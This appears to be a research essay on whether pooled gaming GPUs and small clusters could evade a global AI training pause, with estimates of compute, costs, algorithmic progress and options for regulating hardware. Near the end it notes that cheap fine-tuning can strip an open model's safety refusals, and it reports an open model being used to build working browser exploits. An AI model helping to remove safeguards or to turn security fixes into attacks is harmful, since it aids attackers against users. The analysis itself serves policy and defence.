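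Bitcoin's growth would be hard to copy in a year or two. Jaghouar and colleagues, who cite Bitcoin as a hopeful example, note that it took 12 years to grow from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts. Ethereum mining lasted about seven years. Miners also earned a currency they could sell immediately, and anyone could check their work almost instantly. A training pool has no useful product until the model is good, so somebody has to pay the participants in advance or persuade them to accept a speculative token.

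### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

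Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen before 2030, because it doubts that developers will gather enough machines. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain the trend for three to six years. It also concludes that rules enforced through large data centres can't cover models small enough to train over the internet.

Epoch AI's figure for the speed of Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, looks too high. In the finished run, 17 participants processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, which works out at only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The lower speed is also much closer to Epoch AI's own estimate that Folding@home's peak was 30 times the network's speed, since that peak was 35 times 7 × 10¹⁶ but less than 3 times 9 × 10¹⁷. The largest AI data centres were therefore probably more than 4,000 times faster than the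 network, not about 300 times as Epoch AI states.

Internet runs fell well short of the trend in 2026. Growing 20-fold from Consilience would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and less than twice as much as Consilience. No larger internet run seems to have followed by early December.

A single project with donated chips launched a training run planned to use more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the project would train an open model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens of text. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) that the run was planned to take about three months on 11 Nvidia systems, with 792 chips in total, and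 to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Records come irregularly, so one slow year doesn't disprove the trend. Runs on home graphics cards grew at about Epoch AI's rate, with Pluralis's second run 16 times as large as its first, about a year earlier. But those are only two runs by one company, and the first was tiny. If frontier training compute grew fivefold again in 2026, it is now about 3,000 times that of the largest internet run and more than 50,000 times that of the largest run on home cards.

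A pause would freeze the frontier while internet runs kept growing. At 20-fold a year, they would close a 3,000-fold gap in 2.7 years, instead of almost six without a pause. Buterin's pause would end before then, and after two years internet runs would still be about seven times behind. In a pause lasting decades, even runs that only doubled in size every year would catch up in less than 12 years.

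However, the 20-fold trend came mostly from data-centre chips, and a pause might take many of those away, depending on the registration threshold. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover every server with eight B200s in Covenant-72B's network. Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 would exempt the whole network even if inspectors counted it as one cluster, because 20 such servers add up to only about 360 H100-equivalents.

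## From installed stock to usable training compute

The world's roughly 200 million gaming cards have a combined peak speed equal to about 8 million H100s, but only a small part of that could go into a training run.

One formula combines most of the losses. The number of operations that a pool performs is

F = S × m × p × (h/24) × u × 989 × 10¹² × t

where S is the peak speed of all gaming cards in H100-equivalents, m is the share of that speed in cards with enough memory, p is the share of owners who join, h is the number of hours a day they contribute, and u is utilisation. An H100's peak speed is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and t is the length of the run in seconds, or 8.64 million for 100 days. Dividing F by k, the penalty for training many copies of a model at once, gives the effective compute.

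As with the actual training runs, the estimate measures a pool's speed as the number of H100s that would do the same work running continuously at 40% utilisation.

### Memory, participation and hours

Cards known to have at least 16 GB of memory make up about an eighth of gaming cards but a third of their total speed. The low and middle cases count only these cards. The high case counts every card, because a pipeline can give fewer layers to cards with less memory, though nobody has tried this with millions of cards.

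The best evidence on participation comes from Folding@home. Guru3D's *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance* reports that the project had about 30,000 volunteers before the pandemic and almost 430,000 graphics cards during the 2020 surge. These figures equal about 0.015% and 0.2% of today's 200 million cards, and are used here as the low and middle cases.

The middle case is generous, since training projects have attracted far fewer people. Pluralis's first public run used 1,700 cards, fewer than one in 100,000 of those installed. The high case assumes that 5% of owners, or 10 million people, join. No volunteer project has attracted nearly that many. Ethereum mining used more cards, but miners earned money for taking part.

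The number of participants can also be misleading. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the volunteer network BOINC had over 790,000 active computers in March 2020, with a total speed of 41.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 53 billion FLOP/s per computer, less than 1/700 of the average gaming card's peak, although the two figures probably use different precisions.

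Diskin and colleagues also provide rare evidence on how many hours a day volunteers' devices are active. They recruited 40 volunteers, who contributed 91 devices over eight days to train a Bengali language model. Apart from the start and end of the run, only about 15 to 35 devices were active at once, depending on the local time, which is an average of four to nine hours a day per device. The median volunteer gave about a day and a half of GPU time.

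Some of those devices were free cloud machines, so this is only a rough guide to how people would use their own PCs. Activity also fell in the last three days, probably because the volunteers could see that the model had nearly stopped improving. A pool that ran for 100 days would have to hold people's interest for much longer. The low case assumes four hours a day and the middle case six. The high case assumes 18, which would probably require payment.

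A connected card doesn't spend all its time training. In Pluralis's first run, as Snewin describes, a new machine had to download 2.4 GB for each layer it hosted, and could start only during the first tenth of a training round. If the download took more than five rounds, the machine had to start over. The system also removed any machine that failed twice in a row to exchange updates. Owners who connect for an hour at a time would lose a good part of that hour.

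### Utilisation and the penalty for many copies

The middle case uses the 22% utilisation of Pluralis-8B. The high case assumes that home cards reach 35%, about what an H100 cluster achieved on the same task. The low case assumes 10%, for a pool that accepts slower connections.

The penalty k depends on how many copies of the model the pool trains at once. If the model has 70 billion weights, each copy fills seventy 16 GB cards, or about a hundred of the mixed-size cards in the high case. The pool then trains about 9 copies at a time in the low case, 180 in the middle case and 75,000 in the high case. On Epoch AI's curve, k is 1.5, 2.7 and 8.9, respectively.

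The high-case penalty is very uncertain, and a pool with 75,000 copies might not be able to train one model at all.

### The low, middle and high results

The middle case goes as follows:

1. Cards with enough memory have a combined peak speed of 2.7 million H100-equivalents.
2. If 0.2% of their owners join, the pool has about 50,000 cards and a peak speed of 5,300 H100-equivalents.
3. At six hours a day, the average falls to 1,300.
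4. At 22% utilisation, those cards do the work of 730 H100s running at 40%.
5. Over 100 days, they perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
6. Dividing by 2.7 leaves 9 × 10²³ FLOP of effective compute, about what 270 H100s in one place could do.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of all gaming cards, H100-equivalents | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| Share of that speed with enough memory | one-third | one-third | all |
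| Share of owners who join | 0.015% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Hours a day | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 22% | 35% |
| **Speed of the pool, in H100s at 40% utilisation** | **17** | **730** | **260,000** |
| **FLOP over 100 days** | **6 × 10²²** | **2.5 × 10²⁴** | **9 × 10²⁶** |
| Penalty for many copies | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Speed after the penalty, in H100s at 40% utilisation | 11 | 270 | 29,000 |
| Effective compute over 100 days, FLOP | 4 × 10²² | 9 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

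Pluralis has already reached the low case. Pluralis-8B averaged the speed of 19 H100s at 40% utilisation, slightly more than the 17 in the table.

The company's first run suggests that the middle case is optimistic about how much of each card's capacity is used. If its 1,700 cards were of average speed, the middle assumptions about hours and utilisation predict the work of about nine H100s. The run achieved about two, much closer to the three predicted by the low assumptions.

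The range is very wide, and participation accounts for most of it. In the next table, one factor changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Range | FLOP over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of owners who join | 0.015% to 5% | 1.9 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Hours a day | 4 to 18 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Share with enough memory | one-third to all | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
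| Utilisation | 10% to 35% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total stock of gaming cards, H100-equivalents | 3.6 million to 13 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

Participation changes the result more than 300-fold, while no other factor changes it more than fivefold. It is also the only factor that can bring the middle result below 10²⁴ FLOP, the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. With the other factors at their middle values, a pool of about 20,000 cards with at least 16 GB of memory would reach that cap in 100 days. That is only about 0.01% of the world's 200 million gaming cards, but about 60 times as many nodes as Pluralis-8B had.

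### Small clusters need far fewer recruits

Small unregistered clusters are also exempt. In the earlier illustration, they hold AI chips equal to about 340,000 H100s. If 0.2% of this hardware joined a pool, as in the middle case for gaming cards, and ran all day at 40% utilisation, it would do the work of 680 H100s, nearly as much as the gaming pool.

An organiser would need about 85 servers with eight H100s each, instead of 50,000 gaming PCs. The penalty would also be smaller, because two servers can hold a copy of the 70-billion-weight model. Covenant-72B was trained this way, with about 17 servers at a time. Where a government sets the registration threshold could therefore matter as much as whether it exempts all gaming cards.

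### What the electricity would cost

Home cards use more electricity than data-centre chips for the same work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and costs about $25,000, according to chip data from Epoch AI. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so each H100 accounts for up to about 1,400 watts.

For the home pool, we assume that a PC with a large-memory gaming card draws 400 watts while training, and that electricity costs $0.17 per kilowatt-hour at home and $0.08 in a data centre. Real prices vary a lot between countries, and a card uses less than its full power while waiting for data.

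| | H100 in a data centre | Large-memory card at home |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | about 105 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 22% |
| Power, including the rest of the machine | 1,400 watts | 400 watts |
| Electricity for 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 gigawatt-hours | 4.8 gigawatt-hours |
| Cost of that electricity | $80,000 | $820,000 |
| Cost for 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, middle case | $80,000 | $2.2 million |

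Electricity for the home pool costs about ten times as much per FLOP, and nearly 30 times as much for the same training result. About half of the tenfold difference comes from the assumed prices.

Even so, the cost of electricity wouldn't stop a determined group. In the middle case, each owner would spend about $40 on electricity over 100 days, and the whole pool about $2 million. Paying each owner a dollar a day on top of that would add $5 million. Many companies, and some individuals, could afford that.

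Today, renting servers is an easier way to get the same training result. The servers in Covenant-72B rented for about $50 an hour, or $2.80 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, 270 H100s for 100 days would cost about $1.8 million, slightly less than the home pool's electricity alone. A developer with $2 million therefore has little reason to recruit 50,000 gamers while servers are available to rent, but a pause could make them unavailable.

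The high case would be harder to pay for. If an average gaming PC draws 300 watts, 7.5 million of them running at once would need over 2 gigawatts, and 100 days of electricity would cost about $900 million. Paying each owner a dollar a day would add $1 billion. An organiser spending that much would be far easier to notice than the individual cards.

### Leakage compared with what a pause leaves running

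For Buterin's pause, exempt hardware should be compared with the industrial compute that would still be running. A 99% cut from Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents would leave 157,000. The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, because new chips take time to install.

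Two newer figures support the extrapolated total of about 45 million for December 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 16 million as of the third quarter of 2025, so the same growth gives about 42 million a year later. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a total of 44 million, though some of those sites are still under construction.

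With 45 million H100-equivalents in the world, a 99% cut leaves 450,000 and a 90% cut leaves 4.5 million. After the penalty, the middle pool would add 0.06% to what a 99% cut leaves running, and the high pool would add 6.5%. The high pool would therefore turn a 100-fold reduction into a 94-fold one, or a 63-fold one if every operation counted at full value, without the penalty. By the relative standard, then, leakage from gaming cards doesn't defeat the pause in any of the three cases.

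A 99% cut in industrial compute would leave 450,000 H100-equivalents running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had slightly fewer, 386,000, at the end of 2024. At 40% utilisation, the remaining chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 600 times as much as the middle pool. Epoch AI also calculates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

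A 99% cut therefore needs rules about what the remaining chips may do. A gaming pool hardly matters if they may train models, but if they may run only hospital software and existing chatbots, the pool could be one of the few places where anyone trains new models.

A fixed percentage cut also leaves more hardware running as the industry grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than four times what a 99% cut would now leave running.

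### Leakage compared with a training cap

MIRI's absolute standard gives a very different result. A cap limits the operations a run performs, so a pool's operations count in full even if it uses them inefficiently. The table shows how long each pool would take to reach each proposed cap if it didn't grow.

| Cap, FLOP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (Scher and colleagues, existing models) | about 6 months | 4 days | 16 minutes |
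| 10²⁴ (Scher and colleagues, new models) | nearly 5 years | 40 days | under 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | about 50 years | 13 months | just over a day |
| 10²⁷ (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | thousands of years | over 100 years | about 4 months |

In the middle case, the pool would exceed MIRI's cap in less than six weeks while adding almost nothing to the world's remaining compute. It would exceed the 10²⁵ cap during a two-year pause but not during a one-year pause, and it would never get near 10²⁷.

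The resulting model would be weak by current standards. Over 100 days, the middle pool would supply 9 × 10²³ FLOP of effective compute, about what Meta used to train LLaMA-2-70B. Today's better training methods would produce a stronger model from the same compute, but it would still fall far short of the best open models available before the pause.

A pool that starts with one of those open models is subject to the lower cap on further training. Even the low pool would exceed that cap in about six months, so a government that wants to enforce it can't rely on gaming cards being too slow to break it.

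### Why the Folding@home figure is too high

Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s equals the 16-bit peak speed of about 2,500 H100s. That is 1.6% of the 157,000 H100-equivalents that a 99% cut would have left, based on Epoch AI's 2025 figure, and about 0.5% of what the same cut would leave of today's stock. But 100 days at that speed would provide 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's calculation, about twenty times MIRI's cap.

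That total is an upper bound for the network in 2020, mainly because the machines weren't all running at once. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explains that the project counted any processor or graphics card that had returned work in the last 50 days, so a PC that took part once could stay in the total for seven weeks.

The peak was also brief. Guru3D gives about 0.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before the surge and 0.47 × 10¹⁸ partway through it. The total had passed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ by 26 March, and NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral* later put it above 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Participation then fell, so the average over any 100 days was lower than the peak.

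The total also includes the ordinary processors, which would contribute almost nothing to training a large model.

We can roughly correct for some of this. The lower of the two published peaks, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would give 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. Utilisation of 22% reduces this to 2.3 × 10²⁴, and running only six hours a day reduces it further to 6 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's cap even before the penalty for many copies.

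Accounting for numerical precision, by contrast, raises the estimate. PC Gamer's *Folding@Home is now equivalent to an exascale supercomputer* equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 62,500 Titan RTX cards doing 32-bit arithmetic, or 16 trillion FLOP/s each. Each card's matrix units can do 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast. Folding@home's published speed therefore understates what its best cards could have done in training, though many gaming cards in 2020 had no matrix units.

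Today's cards are also faster. In the middle case, the number of volunteers is about the same as the number of graphics cards Folding@home had in 2020, but together their cards have more than six times the project's peak speed. After the discounts for memory, hours and utilisation, they would still perform about an eighth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why the raw stock is the wrong measure

The opposite mistake is to treat every gaming card as available compute. If they all counted, switching off every industrial chip would cut the world's compute by only 85%, so Buterin could not meet his target while keeping his exemption.

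This ignores how widely ownership is spread. A company can move 100,000 chips to a new training run with one decision. An organiser who wanted the same computing power from gaming cards would have to persuade about 2.5 million owners, and more after allowing for the cards' limited hours of availability, limited memory and slow connections.

The industrial stock needs discounts too. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI spent only about half of its compute that year on research and training. If only a quarter of the 45 million is available for developing frontier models, switching all of it off would still cut usable development compute by more than 99.99% in the middle case and by 99.7% in the high case. A 99% cut that leaves gaming cards alone is therefore possible if it refers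 to compute that people could use to develop AI.

The raw stock is a better guide to how many copies of a small existing model people could run, since each owner can start without waiting for others.

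## How long the exemption holds as methods and chips improve

The estimates of gaming-card pools are based on the chips and training methods of 2026. Both keep improving, so an exemption that is harmless when a pause begins may do harm later. Buterin allows for this with his five-year rule of thumb about supercomputers and laptops, but he doesn't say whether he means training a model or running one. Five years is much too long for running a model and may be too short for training one.

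For training, the rule implies very rapid progress:

1. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.
2. A gaming laptop with the speed of an average gaming card is 25 times slower than one H100.
3. The laptop is therefore about 725,000 times too slow.
4. To close that gap in five years, better chips and better methods together would have to gain a factor of 15 every year.

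Better chips supply little of the improvement required. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth in speed per dollar of about 1.3-fold a year, which comes to less than fourfold over five years. Better methods would have to supply the rest by cutting the compute needed by a factor of nearly 12 every year.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

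The best-known estimate is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that Y years of better methods have the same effect as multiplying N by e^(aY) and D by e^(bY). Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In their best fit, the compute needed halves about every eight months. Their uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the yearly reduction could be from about fivefold to less than twofold.

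This estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most newer estimates include some of the later training and are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then separated the gains due to better methods and data from those due to more compute, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year.

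Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used a simpler method. For each level on a combined test index, Scher measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute.

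| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Small pre-training runs with public methods and data, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | Mostly pre-training, measured by test scores |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | All training |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 |

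These numbers are all uncertain. Scher's results for single capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, but still forecast a 13-fold fall over the next year for one level. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both studies by Ho and colleagues, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

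Scher's figure is high partly because it measures catching up to existing models. Developers can do this by training on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. During a pause, people could use distillation to copy the abilities of released models, but not to reach an ability that no model has yet, because there would be no model to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore the better guide for new and dangerous capabilities.

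If methods improve tenfold a year and chips improve 1.3-fold, the laptop would catch up in slightly over five years, almost exactly as Buterin says. If methods improve threefold a year instead, it would take ten years.

### Whether research can continue without large clusters

All these rates come from years when the leading companies could run any experiment they could pay for. A pause would take away most of their chips, and researchers disagree about how much this would slow the search for better methods.

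*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that algorithmic progress would slow a lot during a pause. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The advantage grows with the size of the run, so developers with more chips gain more from the same invention.

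Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to larger runs. They estimate that all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 together give a gain of 3,360 times for a run of about 10²² FLOP, but perhaps only 20 times for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of text account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as companies buy more hardware. A pool that stays the same size would get no further gains of this kind.

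The extrapolation is very long. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions reach 10²³.

A pause could also make new ideas harder to find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only in large models. Three of the first kind, tested together on a model with 165 million weights, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, attracted little notice in 2019 because researchers tried it on small models that weren't short of memory.

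But an invention that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated how much compute each original paper used. Half of them would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no training. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in a week.

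Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts and most of the later work checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Better data may be easier to develop on small machines than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven generations of public methods and seven of public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. The newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer methods by only 3.7. Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than two days on an RTX 4090, so anyone with a good gaming card could do this type of research. Patel and Han warn that selecting text carefully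 may matter less for big models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm, and that most of the collections they tested come from the same web crawl.

Josephson's main real-world case is DeepSeek, which trained its v3 model with a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, while US export controls limited its supply of chips. That shows how inventive people can be when hardware is scarce. However, the final run used 2.8 million chip-hours, the equivalent of running more than 1,100 data-centre chips for 100 days, so it is weak evidence of what researchers could do with gaming cards. Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds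 of H100s.

Even a 99% cut would leave about 450 times as much hardware for such experiments as Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028. Without rules on how that hardware is used, the research could continue at nearly full speed.

Under a stricter pause that left only exempt hardware, research would probably slow but continue. A server with eight H100s is below the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett also expects scarcity to push researchers towards methods that need little compute, which are the ones that would most help a pool of gaming cards. Inspectors would enforce the draft's ban on such research by checking that approved runs used only algorithms from before the agreement, but they would not inspect an unregistered pool.

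### Pauses of one, two, five and ten years

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If training efficiency triples every year, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. The table repeats the calculation for other pause lengths and rates of improvement. For a pause that slows research, it uses the 1.57-fold gain that Patel and Han measured on small runs. The true rate could be lower, because they measured it while the large companies were free to experiment and publish, or higher, because they didn't count synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

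| Length of pause | Slowed to 1.57-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |
| 10 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁶ |

The last figure in the tenfold column can't be right. An average gaming card could do 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 20 minutes, and nobody expects that to be enough to train a near-frontier model in 2036. Tenfold annual gains may be realistic for a few years, but not for ten.

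The next table shows how soon each estimated pool could train the same capability in a 100-day run, accounting for the penalty for training many copies. It assumes that the number of participants stays the same and that their cards get 1.3 times faster each year. That rate slightly overstates the pools' growth, because people keep their cards for years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Low pool | Middle pool | High pool |
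|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 11 years | 6.6 years | already |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | already |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 1.8 years | already |

The high pool has enough compute to train the capability as soon as a pause begins. A one-year pause holds against the low and middle pools at all three rates. A two-year pause holds against the middle pool unless the compute requirement falls almost tenfold a year, but a five-year pause fails against it unless research slows down a lot. A ten-year pause fails in every case except a low pool combined with slow research.

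The largest training runs today probably use about 14 times as much compute as the example. With threefold gains, the middle pool would take about two years longer to reach a capability that needs that much, and with slowed research, nearly four years longer. A pool that kept recruiting would get there sooner.

A fixed training cap also weakens over time. After five years of threefold annual gains, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today. A government that kept MIRI's cap for that long without stopping research would allow models far more capable than the cap permits now.

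### What already runs on one gaming card

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a 10,000-token answer from a model with 32 billion weights takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as producing three billion such answers. An average gaming card at 22% utilisation would take about 7,000 years to do that training.

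Frontier abilities reach home computers much sooner than Buterin's five years. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models in the world with the best that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, such as an RTX 5090. The home models were about seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on a combined index, and a year in a ranking based on users' preferences.

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. With weights rounded to four bits, a model takes up about 0.54 bytes per weight, and Epoch AI allowed nearly nine gigabytes for working data and software. That leaves room for about 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and 27 billion on an RTX 4090. Models that reason at length need more working memory, so for a 20,000-token answer the limit on the RTX 5090 falls to roughly 25 billion weights. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small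 models for particular tests, so the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on those tests.

Companies trained nearly all such models in data centres, so this lag doesn't show that gamers can train them. A pause would stop most of that training, but some of it took fairly little compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on one RTX 5090, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the middle pool could supply in 100 days.

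Without new frontier models, small ones might also improve more slowly. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms alone cut it about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the gain in how efficiently models run to distillation from ever better models. A pause would leave no better models to distill from, so home models could approach the frozen frontier, but passing it would be much harder.

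### Models that nobody can recall

A pause can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded, and in late 2026 these include the weights of some very capable systems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming and multi-step tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

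Open-weight models can also do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. Epoch AI used it to attack the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. For six releases, the model turned those fixes into working attacks at a cost of about $1,000 each.

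The strongest open models are usually too big for one gaming card. At 0.54 bytes per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 360 gigabytes, which fits on twelve RTX 5090s or five H100s. Either set costs too much for most gamers, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford it. Five H100s are less than a third of MIRI's registration threshold.

Owners can change these models as well as run them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Buterin describes having to retrain an open model to comply as only a "speed-bump". The usual method of fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs little extra memory. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes at most 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 15 hours on an RTX 4090 at 22% utilisation. No proposed training cap is low enough to prohibit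 this, and MIRI's limit on further training of existing models is 50,000 times higher.

The exemption lets people run released models locally, which, unlike training a new frontier model on exempt hardware, needs no pool of machines, organiser or fast connection. Rules on gaming cards would come too late for copies that already exist. But the danger has a rough limit, because although fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and improve it at particular tasks, it is unlikely to turn GLM-5.3 into a superintelligence. Defenders can also study the same weights, learn what attackers could do with them, and use the pause to repair software. A new frontier model could have abilities that nobody has prepared for, and the main purpose of a pause is to prevent that.

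The two leaks could still reinforce each other. An open model that writes good code can also help its owner design and run small experiments, which would speed up the research that makes pools of gaming cards more dangerous. MIRI's researchers worry about a later stage, when AI systems can do frontier research by themselves. They write that a ban on research would be harder to verify if many people had such a system at home.

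## Whether personal GPUs need rules, and whether people would accept them

One gaming PC can run or fine-tune a released model, but training a new model near the frontier takes thousands of linked cards. A government that wants to prevent such training could regulate clusters and pools, the sale or design of new cards, or every card in use. The table lists six options, from lightest to heaviest.

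| Option | Leak it closes | Who bears the burden | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule below large clusters, of about 1,000 H100-equivalents | Training in large data centres | Big companies | Leaves out networks of AI servers as well as gaming pools |
| Registration from 16 H100-equivalents | Small and mid-sized clusters, and on paper gaming pools | Universities, small AI companies, server-rental firms | Many more sites to inspect |
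| A second threshold, based on memory | Training spread over many clusters just below the first threshold | Owners of small clusters with a lot of memory | More sites again, but no gaming PCs |
| Reporting of bulk purchases | Organisers who buy their own cards | Shops, PC builders, internet cafés | Paperwork, and no effect on cards people already own |
| Limits designed into future cards | Training on new cards | Manufacturers, hobbyists, researchers | Takes years, and users may remove the limit |
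| A licence for every GPU | Training and running models on any licensed card | About 200 million owners | Expensive, intrusive and weak against older cards |

### Whom a threshold of 16 H100s affects

Regulating only the largest clusters would take little effort, because governments would mostly deal with companies they already know. But a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would exempt the whole network that trained Covenant-72B, and that training run used 18 times as much compute as the largest one on personal GPUs. Regulating gamers' GPUs while exempting that network would make little sense.

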